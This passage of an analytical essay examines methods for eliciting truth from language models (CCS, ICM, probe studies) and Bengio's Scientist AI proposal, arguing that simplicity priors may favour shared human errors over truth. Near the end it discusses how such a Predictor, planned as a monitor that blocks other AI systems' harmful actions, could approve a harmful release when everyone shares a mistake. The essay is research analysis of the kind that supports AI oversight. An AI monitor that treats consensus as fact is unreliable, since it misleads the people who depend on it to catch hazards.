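Farquhar and colleagues found that the search often picked out the wrong feature. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance. The other two methods mostly separated prompts with "Banana" from prompts with "Shed", and many of the CCS probes did too, some perfectly.

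A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a fictional character, Alice. When the prompt stated what Alice thought of each review, the methods detected whether her opinion matched the proposed answer, rather than whether the review did. In another test, the prompt stated only that Alice was always wrong about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods remained accurate.

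Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still present in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect more advanced methods too. To predict text from the internet, a model needs some representation of what different people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Labels that predict one another

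*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a later method that has come much closer to the accuracy of training on correct labels. ICM looks for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. If the labels mark correct solutions as true, for example, the model should be able to predict each label from the pattern in the others.

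ICM starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it based on the others, and resolves simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being labeled true. It keeps changes that improve the overall score, and sometimes keeps ones that don't, so the search can escape a poor starting point. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels.

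| Task | Training on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

For the last task, only one person labelled each example, so the supplied labels contained mistakes. ICM was also far better than people at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, with 80% accuracy compared with 60%. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety but lower scores for maths and coding.

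The TruthfulQA result is especially encouraging because the model distinguished facts from common misconceptions. The method's accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong, so the model's earlier training must have largely determined which group it labelled "true".

ICM can find only distinctions that the model associates with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model didn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

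*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends such methods against the objection that they could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. It argues that a pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so a theory that contradicts its training data will usually score as less coherent. This is a good reason to expect the methods to reject many falsehoods, but not those that the training data support. The earlier proof about shared error shows that if every source repeats the same mistake, the text can't reveal it.

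### When something else is more prominent than truth

Standard test questions may make unsupervised methods look more reliable than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, related probes and a method that uses less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

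In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge solutions to school maths problems. Mentioning in the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is a more prominent feature for the model than punctuation or tense.

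Political stance interfered more with identifying truth. The researchers used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political stance. Every method's answers matched stance better than accuracy when the prompt asked about stance, and almost every method's answers still did when it asked about accuracy.

The exception was a group of probes based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The strongest direction followed political stance. Combining 128 or more directions gave answers that matched accuracy more closely than they matched stance, so the less prominent directions contained useful information about truth. But this didn't solve the problem on every dataset.

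The methods also failed to recognise questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political opinions, which a good method should score near the middle of the scale. Some methods were good at ranking correct maths solutions above incorrect ones, but all of them were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

In another test, the methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were almost all safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no fully unsupervised method did so more than 75% of the time. The easy-to-hard probe, which used labels only for comparisons between numbers, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B and 67% with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

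## Does recording who said what solve the problem?

Recording who said what stops a system from treating a claim as a fact, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. The Scientist AI proposal therefore adds a preference for simple explanations. This preference should favour the truth when measurements or proofs bear on a claim, but it tends to favour whatever the sources agree on when there are only assertions.

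### From text to records

In ordinary training text, a false statement such as "humans have 48 chromosomes" looks the same as a true one. Bengio and colleagues propose rewriting the text before training, a step they call epistemic contextualisation. This sorts every record into two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that a particular source said something at a given place and date. That record is true if the source made the claim, even if the claim is false.

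A neural network called the Predictor then learns from these records to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a prior over causal models of the world on the records. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

One of the paper's examples comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose list of frequently asked questions states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The sentence would go through four steps:

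1. The pipeline records that the society's web page made this statement in 2025.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for the record. It has to include the claim itself, that the Earth accelerates upward. It can add others, for instance that the society's members share a false belief.
3. The Predictor gives each hidden statement a probability, and training favours probabilities that help to explain this record and all the others.
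4. A user can later ask for the probability of the claim itself. Bengio and colleagues expect the answer to be close to zero, because the claim conflicts with most of the other data.

The rule in step 2 makes the truth of every asserted claim a hidden variable, so a user can ask about the world and not just about what people would say. Bengio (2025) gives this as one purpose of having two kinds of record, along with helping the system learn what is trustworthy, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal. The rule also recreates the model in Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper, with the communication acts as the reports X_i and the truth of the claim as the hidden variable Y.

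Records that name their sources can help a system estimate who is reliable and who copies whom. But rewriting the text this way adds no evidence about Y. If every source shares an error, the records may be equally probable whether the shared belief is true or false, in which case the answer depends on the prior.

### Why the hidden variable should mean truth

Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that gives exponentially more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. In the simplest version, each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability. The full description of a dataset consists of the model plus whatever the model leaves unexplained. An event to which the model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to describe.

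They give several reasons why the shortest models should contain facts. Facts usually cause beliefs, and beliefs cause assertions, so a model that includes the facts should predict the assertions better than one that treats each assertion as unexplained. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can also explain what many people say about the compound in different places and languages.

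The saving can be large. Suppose 100 sources judge a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and each is independently right 95% of the time. Writing down their verdicts one by one takes 100 bits, while writing down whether the claim is true and then which sources were wrong takes about 30.

The remaining worry is that the hidden variable might come to mean something else, such as "most chemists say this". Bengio and colleagues argue that such a meaning would take extra bits to describe. The hidden statement uses the same words as the claims people make, so the shortest model should use one representation for both. A different meaning would also generally fail to fit all the related paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements.

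These are good reasons to expect a common hidden variable behind the assertions, but that variable could be the shared belief. In the example above, the saving of 70 bits comes entirely from the agreement between sources, so it would be the same if they all agreed on a mistake. Paraphrases and translations don't help separate the two meanings, because people paraphrase and translate false beliefs too. Krestnikov's small models mostly showed no preference for the truth over a single false rule, which also suggests that compression alone may not be enough.

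### Three accounts of a shared mistake

To see what simplicity favours, suppose 1,000 sources report on one claim. They all hold the same false belief, and each reports it correctly 95% of the time. There are no measurements. We can describe the reports in three ways:

- **The belief is true.** The claim is a fact, people believe it because it is a fact, and they report what they believe.
- **The belief is false for a reason.** The claim is false, but something caused everyone to believe it, such as a laboratory technique that makes chromosomes hard to count.
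- **There are only beliefs.** People believe the claim and report it, and the account includes no fact behind the belief.

The table gives a description length for each account. The 20 bits for the cause of the error are an illustrative figure.

| Part of the description | The belief is true | The belief is false for a reason | Only beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| The belief | 0 bits (it follows from the fact) | 20 bits (the cause of the error) | 1 bit |
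| The 1,000 reports, given the belief | 286 bits | 286 bits | 286 bits |
| Total | 287 bits | 307 bits | 287 bits |

The reports take the same number of bits in every account, because they depend only on the belief. The correct account is 20 bits longer than the one in which the belief is true, so the prior makes it about a million times less probable. Another million reports would add the same length to every account and leave those odds unchanged.

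The first two accounts also need a general rule that people tend to believe facts. One rule can serve every claim, but it still makes these accounts slightly longer overall than the beliefs-only account if the data contain only assertions. The proposal requires the truth of the claim to be one of the hidden variables, so a beliefs-only model cannot omit it. That variable might explain none of the data, and its probability would then stay at the prior. Or the model might give the fact's name to the belief variable, which already explains the reports. A user who asked whether the claim was true would then get the consensus.

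The penalty for an error depends heavily on how the model describes errors. If 1,000 different causes could each explain the mistake in 20 bits, their combined probability reduces the odds against it from about a million to one to about 1,000 to one. If the model instead assigns a 10% probability to a shared belief being wrong, a false belief takes only 3.2 more bits to describe than a true one, and the odds are nine to one. A model could learn such an error rate from subjects where it has measurements, but applying the rate to other subjects assumes that people are wrong about equally often in both.

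Simplicity can favour the correction even without a measurement of the disputed claim, if the mistake conflicts with something else in the texts. For instance, if the texts gave sperm cells 23 chromosomes and body cells 48, treating 48 as a mistake might be simpler than adding an exception to the rule that sperm carry half the usual number.

### What measurements add

The proposal supplements assertions with measurements and proofs, which can serve as anchors because they don't have to depend on what people believe. Suppose a measurement's result is nine times as probable if the belief is false as if it is true. That result adds about 3.2 more bits to the account in which the belief is true than to the account in which it is false. Seven independent results like this would outweigh the 20-bit penalty.

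Results from the same instrument are not independent in this way, because one excuse can explain them all. When Tjio and Levan counted 46 chromosomes, someone who still believed in 48 could suppose that the new technique always lost two. If that excuse took 15 bits, the account in which 48 was correct would still be 5 bits shorter than the alternative, even if Tjio and Levan had counted a million cells. A second, unrelated technique that also gave 46 would require its own excuse. If that also took 15 bits, the account in which 48 was correct would become 10 bits longer than the alternative, and the odds against it would be about 1,000 to one. The strength of the evidence against a belief therefore depends on how many independent kinds of measurement conflict with it.

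The best argument for the proposal, made by Bengio and colleagues, is that facts constrain one another, so changing one has consequences throughout the dataset. For example, if a flat Earth accelerated upward as one rigid body, objects would fall equally fast everywhere, but the measured acceleration is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles. Someone who defended the Flat Earth claim would have to explain that difference, as well as satellite orbits and why it is night in Tokyo when it is day in London.

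In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio used the same reasoning to explain why many people saying that the Earth is flat wouldn't convince the system. A better explanation is that these people belong to one of the many human groups with false beliefs, because that fits "everything we know about the planet". In 1950, far fewer measurements depended on the human chromosome number than on the shape of the Earth.

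### What counts as a fact?

Anchors can correct a shared error only if the error doesn't get into the factual records. Because the Predictor's target is a probability conditional on the records being true, any statement recorded as a fact has a posterior probability of 1. Later evidence cannot lower that probability unless someone removes or corrects the record.

The boundary between the two kinds of record is not always clear. In his talk, Bengio counts claims in scientific papers as communication acts, which would keep "humans have 48 chromosomes" out of the factual records. But the examples of factual records include conclusions as well as instrument readings. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun", and *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, lists the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are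 true and have overwhelming support. In 1950, however, a careful editor might have thought much the same of the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes, which dozens of studies had upheld.

Raw data can contain the same error. Hsu's count of 48 chromosomes was a measurement, and a pipeline might reasonably have recorded it as one. Recording that Hsu counted 48 would be safer than recording that the cells had 48, because the first record is still true if he miscounted.

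A shortcut for an early prototype would make this problem worse. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested having language models draw up a list of verified facts with some human oversight, starting with statements that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that a quick prototype along those lines was "exactly the plan". Relying on near-universal agreement is a sensible way to avoid controversy, but it doesn't establish that a statement is true. The system would treat the most widely shared mistakes as facts and could never revise them.

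Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualisation may occasionally introduce errors. They recommend data-quality checks and, in safety-critical uses, more uncertainty or a refusal to answer. The data-quality checks would have to use something other than general agreement to find a mistake that everyone makes.

### Which claims have anchors?

The strength of the proposal varies with the subject.

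| Kind of claim | Possible anchors | Protection against a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and the behaviour of programs | Proofs and program outputs | Strong where they exist |
| Physical quantities | Measurements by several methods | Strong |
| Forecasts, such as 1.5°C of warming by 2035 | Past measurements and physical laws, then the outcome | Moderate until the outcome is known |
| Historical events | Physical remains, for some events | Often weak |
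| Motives and private thoughts | Behaviour and other indirect signs | Weak |
| Moral claims | None that everyone accepts | None |

Much of what people want to know falls in the lower half of the table. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most topics we want predictions about have no ground truth in the data, such as psychology, history, society and what people actually want. The data usually contain only what people have said about these topics, often with contradictions. The paper classifies intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor can at best estimate their probability. The paper also says that the system is not guaranteed to converge to the moral truth, if there is one.

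For these topics, the proposal relies on the hidden variable for each claim. Whenever someone asserts something about history, training makes the Predictor give a probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that this practice, together with the structure of language, will help the Predictor apply what it has learned about scientific facts to other subjects. It may well learn what it means for a historical claim to be true, and which authors tend to be careful. But practice at giving probabilities isn't evidence about which claims are true, and an author who is careful about chemistry can still repeat a historical error that all other authors make.

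### Premises that need testing

Bengio and colleagues describe the idea that the hidden variables will mean truth as a premise that supporters of the system should test, not as something they have proved, and they suggest ways to test it. One is to ask about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something people say. Others check whether the answers stay the same after paraphrasing or translation, and whether they are consistent when claims contradict or imply one another. Another is to use the factual form for kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as things people said.

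These tests could show that a variable's meaning has drifted, but a consistent shared mistake could pass most of them. A better test would be to train the system on records from before scientists overturned a consensus, such as biology up to 1955, and check how much probability it assigns to the old view. But success on a question that scientists later settled by measurement would be weaker evidence of how the system handles questions that nobody can measure.

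In the talk, Bengio also said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning, although he had arguments against it. He suggested checking the variables against the meanings an ordinary language model gives to the same statements. This would reveal a strange meaning, but it might not distinguish "this is true" from "people generally believe this", since the ordinary model also learned from what people wrote.

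The theorems also don't establish that the data are sufficient. The paper assumes that the dataset becomes informative, meaning that as records accumulate, they eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all observable variables together would. For chromosomes, this amounts to assuming that the results of better microscopy will eventually enter the data. For motives, even an informative dataset would not be enough, because two causal models can match on everything observable and differ on what someone intended. The paper gives a harmless example of two models that observations can't distinguish, one in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and one in which mass in pounds determines mass in kilograms.

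The accuracy results are weaker than their name suggests. With enough data and computation, the Predictor should correctly classify observable statements that follow from the records, but Bengio and colleagues note that most statements don't. For those, its answer is expected only to approach the posterior probability. If the posterior gave the false claim that humans have 48 chromosomes a probability of 99%, a Predictor that answered 99% would meet this standard. It would also be honest by the paper's definition, which allows for mistakes caused by insufficient data or a bad prior.

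According to the paper, weak anchoring should lead to uncertainty. But a simplicity prior doesn't guarantee this. In the example of the three accounts, the prior favoured the consensus by a million to one even though no measurements bore on the claim. A more cautious prior would have to treat shared errors as common, and we can't work out from the text how common to assume they are.

This matters because the system's first planned use is to check the actions of other AI systems and block those likely to cause harm. If everyone wrongly believed that a chemical was safe, and no measurement suggested otherwise, an honest Predictor could approve its release. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to the posterior. They say it is a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

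### A parallel with human preferences

Choosing the simplest explanation has a similar problem when an observer tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of preferences and a planner, which turns preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, but sees neither the preferences nor the planner. Any preferences are then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences.

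Armstrong and Mindermann point out three simple explanations that fit any behaviour, and each has a counterpart for assertions, so we can't assume that the simplest explanation is the right one.

| Explanation of the person's behaviour | Counterpart for assertions |
|---|---|
| They want to do exactly what they do, and always succeed | Every shared belief is true |
| They want nothing and just act that way | There are only beliefs |
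| They want to do anything except what they do, and always fail | Every shared belief is false |

We can build each of these three explanations from a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. Reversing both the preferences and the planner in any explanation also barely changes its length, much as swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves the distribution of reports unchanged.

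A realistic explanation has to include details that these three leave out. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to treat that as a bias and specify its size for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, and that behaviour can't supply them.

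The claim that the realistic explanation is longer than the simple ones is a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments but not proved. One objection is that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. A physicist could also "explain" every event by starting with an empty universe and a law that lists everything that happens. But the shortest way to generate that list may be through the real laws, which would make the artificial explanation slightly longer. Likewise, the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be through their real preferences.

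When applied to assertions, the objection supports Bengio and colleagues. If the shortest way to generate what people say is through the facts that caused them to say it, simplicity will favour models that contain those facts. But simplicity won't necessarily identify the facts people are wrong about, since each error still needs a cause. Even with the objection, the reversed explanation is about as short as the original.

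Another difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention, is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. In most scientific problems, enough data eventually outweigh it, but no amount of data can do so when two accounts predict exactly the same records. The 20-bit penalty for a shared error could be 5 bits in one reasonable language and 50 in another, and nothing in the text would justify choosing one language over the other.

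Identifying truth has an advantage over identifying preferences, because further evidence is often available. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer knows everything about the person's behaviour and has nothing else to consult. But someone who has read every assertion about chromosomes can still look through a microscope. One verified claim is usually enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

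The advantage largely disappears for claims about what people want. To judge whether "most people want privacy more than convenience" is true, the Scientist AI would have records of what people said they wanted and perhaps measurements of what they did. If someone asks for privacy and then gives it up for a small discount, neither would show whether that choice reflected what they want or was a mistake.
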